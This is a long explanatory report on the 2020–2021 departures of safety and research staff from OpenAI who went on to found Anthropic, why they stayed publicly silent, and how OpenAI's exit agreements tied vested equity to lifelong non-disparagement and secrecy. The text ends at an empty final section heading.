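# The public silence of the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2020–2021, and what outside overseers could not learn

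## The people who left OpenAI in 2020–2021 and what they said in public

Between December 2020 and the first months of 2021, about a dozen people left OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Several had run its safety, policy or research work, and most went on to found Anthropic, today one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Later accounts agree that the leading figures in the group had stopped trusting OpenAI's management, but for years they said almost nothing of the kind in public. Their silence matters because much of what outside overseers can learn about an AI laboratory depends on what its staff choose to tell them. Outside overseers are the people who judge a company without working in it: non-executive directors, funders, investors, legislators and regulators.

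### OpenAI in 2020

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its declared purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system better than people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everybody. Musk, who had put in $38 million according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), left in early 2018. Large models turned out to be very expensive, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

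The nonprofit's board controlled this subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came before profit, even if their own holdings lost value. The 2018 charter made an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. On paper, then, a worried employee could go to directors who owed their duty to the mission and had the power to act.

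### Who left

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving and that "a handful" of colleagues were joining him in a new project. Later accounts give higher numbers. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the AI industry, published an account of the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a summary of that account by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), says that seven people resigned together at a single video meeting in December 2020. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least eleven departures by June 2021, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Most of the difference arises because some people left weeks after the first group.

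| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Anthropic, chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic, president |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability (how models work inside) | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
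| Jared Kaplan | Physicist, worked on scaling laws | By early 2021 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws | By early 2021 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Tom Brown | Engineering of GPT-3 | By early 2021 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Benjamin Mann | Engineering of GPT-3 | By early 2021 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Tom Henighan | Research | By early 2021 | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Research | January 2021 | Anthropic |
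| Amanda Askell | Policy research | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of language-model alignment | January 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Jackson | Engineering | By early 2021 | A project of his own |

In the table, "scaling laws" are the patterns that let researchers predict how much a model will improve as its size, data and computing power increase. Some dates come from LinkedIn profiles and are only as accurate as those profiles.

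Christiano left a few weeks after the Amodeis and went to a nonprofit that sold nothing, where he did theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Any reasons the Anthropic founders had to stay quiet as OpenAI's competitors don't obviously apply to him.

"Safety staff" is also a loose label. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models on which the company built its commercial product. People outside the company have objected to describing him simply as its former head of safety. The objection is fair, but because he set the research direction and sat with the executives, he also knew more about how the company made decisions than a safety researcher on a separate team would have.

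### What they said until 2023

OpenAI published the first public document, its "Organizational update" of 29 December. The company thanked Amodei for his part in GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said that the new project would probably do more research and less product development. Altman wished the founders well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". The post included a passage from Amodei's farewell to staff earlier that month, in which he thanked Altman, said he was proud of the shared work and predicted that OpenAI would do "really great things". The rest of the post announced Mira Murati's promotion to lead research, product and partnerships, and quoted Altman as saying that the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger".

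Readers of OpenAI's statement would have learned only that some researchers preferred research to products. It doesn't mention any disagreement, name the colleagues, or suggest that the two sides had negotiated with lawyers involved. According to Roose, Amodei spoke at a meeting that ended with OpenAI removing the seven from the call, cancelling their email and Slack accounts, and remotely locking their laptops. The dates fit, so the friendly quotation in OpenAI's statement may have come from that meeting.

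Anthropic introduced itself publicly on 28 May 2021, when it announced that it had raised $124 million. Anthropic (2021) described its team by their earlier research, including work on GPT-3, scaling laws and interpretability, and promised steerable, interpretable and robust systems. It did not explain why people who had done that research at OpenAI now needed a different laboratory. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) could only compare how the two companies described themselves, OpenAI as a "research and deployment" company and Anthropic as a "safety and research" one.

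On the day of the launch, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), in the Financial Times, traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment, with research and commercial aims in conflict. So five months after the departures, anyone who followed the industry could know that there had been a quarrel and roughly what it was about. They could not know whether anybody had accused a particular executive of anything, and no founder had given even the general account on the record.

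In interviews, the founders explained themselves in similarly general terms. In March 2022 the Amodeis appeared together on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and presented Anthropic as a focused research bet by a small group who saw safety the same way. In July 2023 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked Dario Amodei why he had left OpenAI. According to the transcript published by Fortune (2023), Amodei said that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not give them good values, so safety needed work of its own. He said the people who believed this trusted one another and started a company. This explanation is clear and may well be sincere, but it covers only the convictions of those who left. A listener could have concluded that OpenAI's executives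 merely lacked enthusiasm for the second idea.

That same month Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He spoke about the risk that models might help people make biological weapons, and he asked for a secure supply chain, a testing and auditing regime, and public funding for measuring AI systems. He knew first-hand how OpenAI had made its safety decisions, but his testimony dealt with the technology and with policy.

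### When a fuller account appeared

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, reporters began looking for earlier trouble. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that before leaving, members of the Anthropic group had tried to get the board to remove Altman. Two books followed in May 2025: Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, in which the departure is called "The Divorce", and *The Optimist*, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. Later that year Sutskever, who had also left OpenAI by then, gave a deposition in a lawsuit Musk had brought, and a lawyer asked him about the conditions Amodei had set for staying.

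The most detailed accounts came in 2026. In late March the Journal published a long history of the feud by Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* called it the most complete version so far. On 6 April the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had obtained memos by Sutskever and, as Tech Brew reported that day, more than 200 pages of notes Amodei had kept while at OpenAI. Roose's article came out at the end of September.

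| Date | Where it appeared | Where the information came from | Years since December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | New York Times | Unnamed people | 2.9 |
| May 2025 | Books by Hao and Hagey | Interviews and documents | 4.4 |
| October 2025 | Sutskever's deposition | Sworn testimony | 4.8 |
| March 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Current and former staff of both companies, people close to the leaders | 5.3 |
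| April 2026 | New Yorker | Amodei's notes, Sutskever's memos | 5.3 |
| April–May 2026 | Musk v. Altman trial | Sworn testimony | 5.4 |
| September 2026 | The Atlantic | Interviews, internal emails and chats | 5.8 |

None of these began with one of the people who left publishing a complaint under their own name. Some of those people very likely talked to reporters, but readers cannot tell which details came from whom. The notes are the closest thing to a statement from 2020, and Amodei wrote them as a private record.

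The trial tested little of this. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Altman and the company answered that nobody had promised to keep it one forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have control. Over three weeks in Oakland, the jury heard Musk, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had resigned in 2024. AP's report names no Anthropic founder among the witnesses. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Because the ruling rested on a time limit, it did not settle whether Altman misled anybody. It therefore supports neither Musk's account nor OpenAI's, and it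 has even less bearing on what Amodei alleged.

### What had stayed private

The later accounts include many colourful details (stuffed animals, a rapper, a panda costume). Their substance is three overlapping themes: broken promises, a general distrust of Altman, and quarrels over power and credit.

The earliest alleged broken promise dates from 2018. According to the Journal account in To Vima, Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted, though strictly Altman could have kept both, since being able to fire the chief executive is not the same as running the company.

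The allegation most relevant to safety is about Microsoft. Amodei wanted the 2019 investment contract to protect the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese financial news site's summary of Roose's article, the reasoning was that OpenAI would most likely help such a rival by letting it acquire OpenAI, so Microsoft must have no veto over an acquisition. With a veto, Microsoft could stop OpenAI from keeping the promise.

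Accounts differ on what Altman did next. In 龙's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given way to get the deal done or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it. *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports only a suspicion that Altman had not raised it. According to 量子位, Altman first agreed to take care of the clause, failed to get it into the contract, and let Amodei think the two companies had discussed it. Tech Brew, drawing on the New Yorker's report on the notes, wrote that Amodei found out about a Microsoft veto as the deal was closing. Altman has said he does not remember the dispute.

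Three of those four versions summarise one magazine article, so their agreement is weak evidence, and their differences may be errors in retelling it. The notes are a separate source, but they come from the same man. The contract would show whether Microsoft held a veto but not what Altman had asked for, which is what the charge of lying depends on.

A similar but smaller episode occurred while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 with selected customers. Amodei asked Altman who had access, and Altman sent him a list of approved customers. Amodei later said he had come across a longer list, and 量子位 reports that he suspected management of bypassing the approval process to move the product along. The Chinese summaries of Roose's account include no explanation from Altman for the second list, which may have been longer simply because customers had been added. Amodei was already keeping a record of times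 he thought he had been misled, and he added this episode to it.

By then the distrust was general, and Amodei wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the memos and notes as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The Journal reports that in early 2020 Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of getting colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, but when Daniela Amodei brought in that executive, who knew nothing about it, Altman denied having said so. The siblings shouted at him. The account is damaging if accurate, but it comes from interviews with people who had taken sides.

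Distrust of the wider leadership went back to 2017, when OpenAI badly needed money. According to Roose, Brockman and Sutskever devised a plan for governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, to bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. In an email that December, Amodei warned them that the plan would fuel an arms race and damage the company's moral standing. The Journal gives a milder account of an idea that Brockman suggested and the organisation "briefly batted around", but also reports that Amodei considered quitting. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country.

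Other quarrels were the kind any company might have. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project. He was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and he felt that Altman played down his contributions. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei in writing of using bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted him point by point. Earlier, when Dario Amodei became vice president in 2019, Altman wrote to the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". So a year before he left, Amodei had already agreed to limit what he said about OpenAI's work as part of a bargain over his position.

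The talks also broke down over control. According to the Journal, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and he said he could not work with Brockman. Roose reports a further condition, that the safety team be able to stop a product release. OpenAI refused. Amodei's allies saw a veto as the one safeguard that commercial pressure could not override, while others thought it looked like an attempt to take over. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would call his preferred course the morally right one, which made "because safety" a way to win any argument. People at OpenAI have described the Amodei siblings as hungry for power. A safety veto would give its holders power whatever the motive for seeking it, so the demand alone does not rule out either side's reading. As The Decoder reads her account, Hagey finds plenty of evidence that safety was a real cause of the split,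 and plenty of personal grievance too.

The founders' own statements eventually moved the same way. Benjamin Mann said on a podcast in 2025 that they had felt safety was not the priority at OpenAI when it mattered. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* calls this the most direct remark from any of them. The Decoder reported that Amodei, explaining in another interview why he had left, said that working for someone who is "not an honest person" cannot succeed. He did not name the person, but the context made clear whom he meant. He was milder in February 2026, when he told an Indian podcaster that he and some colleagues had simply had their own idea of how to build AI. He added that he had doubted how serious OpenAI's commitment was, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*.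 By June he was asking Bloomberg's interviewer why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*.

### The memo of March 2026

Amodei was much blunter in a memo he wrote to Anthropic's staff between the podcast and the Bloomberg interview. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon and had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The talks collapsed, the government moved to bar Anthropic from federal systems, and OpenAI announced a contract of its own within hours. Amodei wrote the memo while this was going on, and it leaked to The Information, a technology news site. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's approach to the contract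 "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's employees gullible and its supporters "Twitter morons".

Amodei wrote the memo for colleagues, and somebody else made it public, so it doesn't prove that he had decided to speak out. But he sent it to the staff of a large company during a political fight, when a leak was a real possibility. He also connected the new dispute with the old one. In what appears to be the same message, which the Journal quotes from Slack, he wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman".

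On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic run of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Nolan's report of the apology does not mention Amodei's older charge that he had watched Altman behave this way before.

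## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

The people who left may have stayed silent because they had promised to. For years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. The public learned of this only in May 2024, when Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreement and then published the documents. They date from 2023 and 2024, so they show how the system worked some three years after the Anthropic founders left. It is harder to establish how much of it existed in December 2020, and whether the founders signed something different.

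### From resignation to signature

OpenAI, like most start-ups, paid its staff largely in equity. Employees received "units" that gave them a stake in the for-profit company and vested over time. People in the technology industry tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. But under OpenAI's joining paperwork, the company could cancel a departing employee's vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so a new employee who read that condition had little reason to worry about it.

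OpenAI told a departing employee in a separation letter (OpenAI, 2024) that vesting would stop on the last day of work, and that the employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. But the release, a long contract, became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. In exchange, the employee would only keep the units that had already vested, with no severance pay or anything else new.

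One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told by email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". According to Piper, most people gave in.

One former employee who did not sign, and who hired a lawyer, then received a different threat. OpenAI wrote that people who had not signed the exit documents could not take part in future tender offers. OpenAI's units do not trade on a stock exchange, so these organised sales were the main way for former employees to turn them into cash. Someone excluded from the sales might own units worth millions of dollars and be unable to spend any of that money. OpenAI could make this threat and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The holding company's agreement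 gave it complete discretion over who could sell, and allowed it to reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero.

### What the release forbade

Much of the 2024 release is an ordinary waiver of the employee's claims over pay, discrimination, wrongful dismissal and so on. But several clauses restrict, in different ways, what the employee may say after leaving.

Under the non-disparagement clause, the employee promises not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. A disparaging statement, unlike a defamatory one, can be true and based on public facts. The clause also protects the company's officers, directors, employees and equity holders, so it would cover an attack on Altman personally and perhaps one on an investor such as Microsoft. OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee. The main limit on the clause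 is that it covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a researcher could argue that it didn't apply to a sober technical criticism. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, signed the release when she left OpenAI. She has said she assumed at the time that it could not cover true and reasonable statements.

A separate clause made the agreement a secret "now and forever". The employee could show it to a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser and close family, and would be liable if any of them talked. This was probably the most harmful term for outsiders, because they could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed, and those who had signed were not allowed to say so.

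The release also repeated and widened the confidentiality agreement that employees had signed on joining. It covered OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies", and required the chief operating officer's written consent before any disclosure. Under terms like these, Amodei's story about the Microsoft veto would breach confidentiality even if the non-disparagement clause were lifted, because it concerns the contents of a contract.

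People disagreed most about the non-interference clause, in which the employee agrees not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees, founders, suppliers, vendors or investors. Some former colleagues and outside critics read it as forbidding almost anything that might reduce the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this was a wild misreading and that the clause was meant to stop people who left from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and had until recently been under one of the agreements.

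The wording supports Hilton's reading. Elsewhere the release refers to the employee's "non-solicitation obligations", meaning promises not to lure away staff or customers, but it has no clause by that name. The non-interference sentence is the obvious place to find them. Even on his reading, a former employee who put off a prospective investor by saying that OpenAI neglected safety might well have interfered with a relationship the clause protects. Investors are among the outside overseers who would most want to hear such a warning.

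Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, and for the company's legal fees if it won. OpenAI could also demand the equity back, so even someone who had signed could lose it over a critical blog post years later. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco.

The release still allowed the employee to give information to state and federal agencies, take part in their investigations, exercise rights under federal labour law, and obey a court order, although the employee had to notify OpenAI's HR department of such an order. It had no similar exception for a voluntary conversation with a member of Congress, a foreign government or a charitable funder. It was less clear whether the employee could disparage OpenAI to its own directors, because the clause forbade disparagement to a "third party" and a director might not be one.

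### The disclosures of May 2024

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, amid speculation about why several senior OpenAI staff had just resigned. In a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, she wrote that the speculation had "filled the void" because no former employee was talking, and that the exit agreement explained their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity, was one source for the story.

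In a response quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Futurism thought this seemed to contradict Kokotajlo, but both accounts could be true. OpenAI could have threatened to cancel people's equity without ever having to do it, because the threat was enough to make them sign.

Altman apologised the next day. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai", and that he had not known about the provision but should have. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision had been there since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

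Four days later Vox published documents that made these statements hard to accept. Kwon's name was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the release for the company. Altman had provided all three signatures on the holding company's agreement of 10 April 2023, which contained the powers to cancel equity and block sales. Gizmodo concluded that the papers "suggest Altman did know".

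The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the terms, though it is fair to suspect he did. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read the relevant pages. But the signatures do show that he had the terms in front of him a year before he said he was unaware of them. It is harder to believe that the executives who ran the exit process didn't know, since their staff were citing the equity condition in emails that spring.

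OpenAI then sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. According to *OpenAI Fallout*, the company promised in the memo not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", and not to enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had signed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* described this as a reversal of the company's policy. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

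The release was less uniform than the announcement had implied. Some people received an email saying that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Others were released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Barnes, who got the narrower version, pointed out that the agreement could be changed only in a writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear. Another former employee noticed that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on revealing that the agreement existed, so thanking the company in public could itself be a breach. This person asked HR for permission to mention the agreement and received it.

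OpenAI also did not firmly promise equal access to tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. That history is reassuring, particularly for anyone who had gone to a competitor, but OpenAI kept its discretion over future sales.

### Which terms applied in 2020 and 2021

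OpenAI had no equity to give before it set up the capped-profit company in March 2019, so it had much less to threaten people with if they left before then. They could still face a non-disparagement clause. The former employee who wrote to HR had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and had signed one.

The staff who left in 2020–2021 did so after that change. In a filing with California for 2020, OpenAI stated that the nonprofit's officers held direct or indirect interests in the for-profit partnership, but the filing does not show what research and policy staff held. Most of the group had joined OpenAI before 2019 or soon after, so many probably had some vested units by the end of 2020, though the amounts are undocumented. The units were worth much less then than in May 2024, when investors valued the company at about $80 billion.

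| Term | Evidence that reaches back to 2020–2021 | Where the details come from |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement on leaving | A former employee from 2017 had signed such a clause | Release of 2024 |
| Secrecy about the agreement | The same person felt unable to mention it without permission | Release of 2024 |
| Vested equity depends on signing | Kwon dated the provision to 2019 | Holding company agreement of 2023, letter of 2024 |
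| 60 days to sign | Indirect: the 2024 letter applies the condition to older grants | Letter of 2024 |
| Seven days before the offer lapses | None | Release of 2024, emails to staff |
| Exclusion from tender offers | None | Holding company agreement of 2023, later letters |
| Unlimited damages and legal fees | None | Release of 2024 |

The indirect evidence for the 60-day limit is the wording of OpenAI's 2024 letter. The letter refers to unit grants the holding company made under its earlier names, including "OpenAI Holdings, LP", and treats the condition as part of all of them. A template letter is weak proof of what a particular grant contained in 2019, but it fits Kwon's date.

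OpenAI did not ask everybody to sign. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who left before any of his equity had vested, has said he was never under a non-disparagement agreement. Piper took his case as some evidence that the company did not impose the terms uniformly in those years, but it may only mean that OpenAI did not ask people who had no vested equity to lose. Chris Painter, Remco Zwetsloot and Holden Karnofsky, a former director, also said they had not signed. Gretchen Krueger and Evan Hubinger were under no such obligation either, and Cullen O'Keefe wrote the same about himself, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*.

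None of these people was among the safety staff who left in 2020–2021. Those who left a few weeks after the founders, such as Paul Christiano and Amanda Askell, may have received OpenAI's standard exit papers of the time. If so, their papers would have included a one-sided clause, and OpenAI's May 2024 promise would have covered them.

### What the Anthropic founders may have signed

The founders left as a group after months of bargaining, unlike an employee who gets a form by email with a week to return it. 量子位, summarising Roose's account, reports that they had a secret Slack channel called "BATNA" (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). After the talks about staying failed, the two sides discussed how many OpenAI employees the group could take, how long each side would refrain from hiring the other's people, whether the group could keep internal research material, and whether either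 side could speak ill of the other in public.

According to the summary, the founders had a few weeks to invite OpenAI staff to join them, after which Anthropic could not actively recruit from OpenAI for a year. The summary gives no outcome on public criticism. If the two sides negotiated over criticism and reached a deal on hiring, they may well have reached one on criticism too. Such a deal would naturally have bound both sides.

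OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses also suggests that some such agreements existed, since the company would have had little reason to write it otherwise, although it named nobody. In an online discussion soon afterwards, Piper said she knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email, apart from people with mutual agreements. She wrote that these included Ilya Sutskever and "likely also Anthropic leadership". Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception referred only to the original Anthropic departures and perhaps a few other senior people.

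Piper had seen many documents and spoken to many former employees, so her "likely" deserves some weight. Hilton knew the company from the inside, but he called his view a guess, and both were in the same discussion, so they may not have reached the same view independently. It is reasonable to infer that the founders had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, but no signed agreement has surfaced and neither company has publicly confirmed one.

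A mutual non-disparagement clause, if it existed, would have bound OpenAI as well. That would fit the warm tone of OpenAI's farewell post in December 2020, but companies often praise departing executives without a contract requiring it. A mutual clause would also have stayed in force after May 2024, when OpenAI released most other former employees from their non-disparagement obligations. The founders would then have been among the few former employees still barred from criticising the company, and perhaps from disclosing that they were barred.

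If Amodei signed a non-disparagement agreement, his recent behaviour suggests that he no longer takes it seriously. *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, a Journal article republished by Mint, reports that in messages to colleagues he compared the legal fight between Altman and Musk to the one between Hitler and Stalin. He also likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Under a clause like the one in the 2024 release, these messages would be breaches, because Anthropic's employees are third parties. Perhaps the founders' clause was narrower, or it had expired, or both sides had tacitly given up on it, or it never existed.

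He was more careful earlier. 量子位 reported that during OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, an Anthropic communications executive reminded him to delete harsh internal messages about OpenAI. That advice could have come from worry about a contract or from fear of embarrassment if the messages leaked.

### Whether the agreements were enforceable

OpenAI is not known to have gone to court or arbitration over one of these clauses, so their enforceability is untested. There are decent arguments that the standard release would have been at least partly unenforceable, based on several bodies of law that changed between 2020 and 2024.

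The simplest argument against enforcing OpenAI's release comes from ordinary contract law. A contract needs consideration, meaning that each side must get something in return for what it promises, but an employee who signed the release received only units that had already vested. A contributor to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* thought the agreement "completely unenforceable", with caveats, because the law does not generally let one side impose new terms on the other without offering anything new. The contributor had not seen the contracts or researched California law.

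OpenAI could reply that the units had always depended on signing a general release, so the employee had never owned them unconditionally. Because people understand a general release to mean a waiver of legal claims, this argument defends that waiver better than it defends a lifelong ban on criticism. Barnes later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. California also forbids employers to demand a release in exchange for wages already due. This would help a former employee if a court counted the units as wages, but it is an open question whether stakes in a partnership qualify.

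California's Silenced No More Act, the state law most directly about silence, took effect in January 2022, too late for those who left in 2020–2021. It bars separation agreements from preventing people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. An agreement with a non-disparagement clause that could restrict talk about working conditions must also include a sentence explaining this right. The 2024 release has an exception for sexual harassment and abuse but no sentence that broad, and the omission would have given a departing employee a further argument. In 2020 the state's rules on silence mostly concerned employment conditions and the settlement of harassment or discrimination claims, though California already protected employees who reported suspected lawbreaking to a government agency.

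Federal labour law moved in the same direction. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In 2020 the National Labor Relations Board held in *Baylor University Medical Center* that merely offering a severance agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms was lawful if the circumstances weren't coercive. The board overturned that approach in February 2023, in *McLaren Macomb*. A junior researcher therefore had a much stronger objection to OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 than at the end of 2020. But the Act doesn't protect supervisors or managers, so it probably excluded Dario and Daniela Amodei and others who ran teams.

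Since 2011, the whistleblower rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has prohibited anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. By 2016 the SEC was also penalising employers that let people report but made them give up the financial reward for doing so. The wording of OpenAI's 2024 release comes close to this. It allows reports to agencies but waives the employee's right to "any monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursues on the employee's behalf. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, partly over the waiver of rewards.

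These protections are strongest for reports of illegal conduct, and most of what troubled the 2020–2021 leavers probably wasn't illegal. It is not an offence to break a promise to a colleague or to release a model faster than the safety team would like. The Microsoft clause might have interested California's attorney general, who supervises charities, if somebody could show that OpenAI's executives had misled the nonprofit's board about it. It might have interested the SEC if they had misled investors. Almost none of these laws would have protected someone who reported a general belief that Altman could not be trusted with AGI.

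The negotiated mutual agreement that Piper and Hilton suspected the founders of signing would probably also have been harder to challenge than OpenAI's standard form. Each side would have given the other a real promise, so the founders could not have argued that the contract lacked consideration, meaning that they got nothing in return. They were senior people and had time to take legal advice.

Any other former employee, even one with a good case, faced the prospect of arbitration against a rich company, with their equity at risk in the meantime and the company's legal fees to pay if they lost. Hilton argued that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had enforced the agreement, and that the agreement's main effect came from how constrained each person felt. That seems right, so we can't tell from the contract alone how many people it silenced, because some signatories may have feared it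 and others may never have noticed the clause.

### Anthropic's own agreements

Soon after OpenAI backed down, the public learned that Anthropic had asked some of its departing staff for similar promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote in mid-2024 that he knew from private information that some Anthropic employees had signed non-disparagement agreements and were not allowed to disclose them.

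Sam McCandlish, one of the Anthropic founders who had left OpenAI, answered publicly in July. He said that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had come to see that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, he wrote, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on that point. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

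McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on such a promise. An employee who refused Anthropic's terms lost only severance, which an employer does not otherwise owe, while one who refused OpenAI's risked losing equity that might be most of several years' pay. Anthropic's terms also applied to fewer people, because employees who resign do not usually get severance.

The two companies were closer on secrecy. While Anthropic's agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them, outsiders had the same difficulty interpreting a former employee's silence. McCandlish's offer was also limited, since it clearly allowed people to raise safety concerns but left it uncertain whether they could criticise, say, the company's business conduct. In October 2024 Anthropic added a related commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules.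 Any non-disparagement clause it offered would have to allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

McCandlish wrote as a representative of Anthropic about Anthropic's contracts. He was also one of the people who might have signed a mutual agreement with OpenAI, and he did not say in his reply whether he had.

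## Professional, personal and strategic reasons for staying silent

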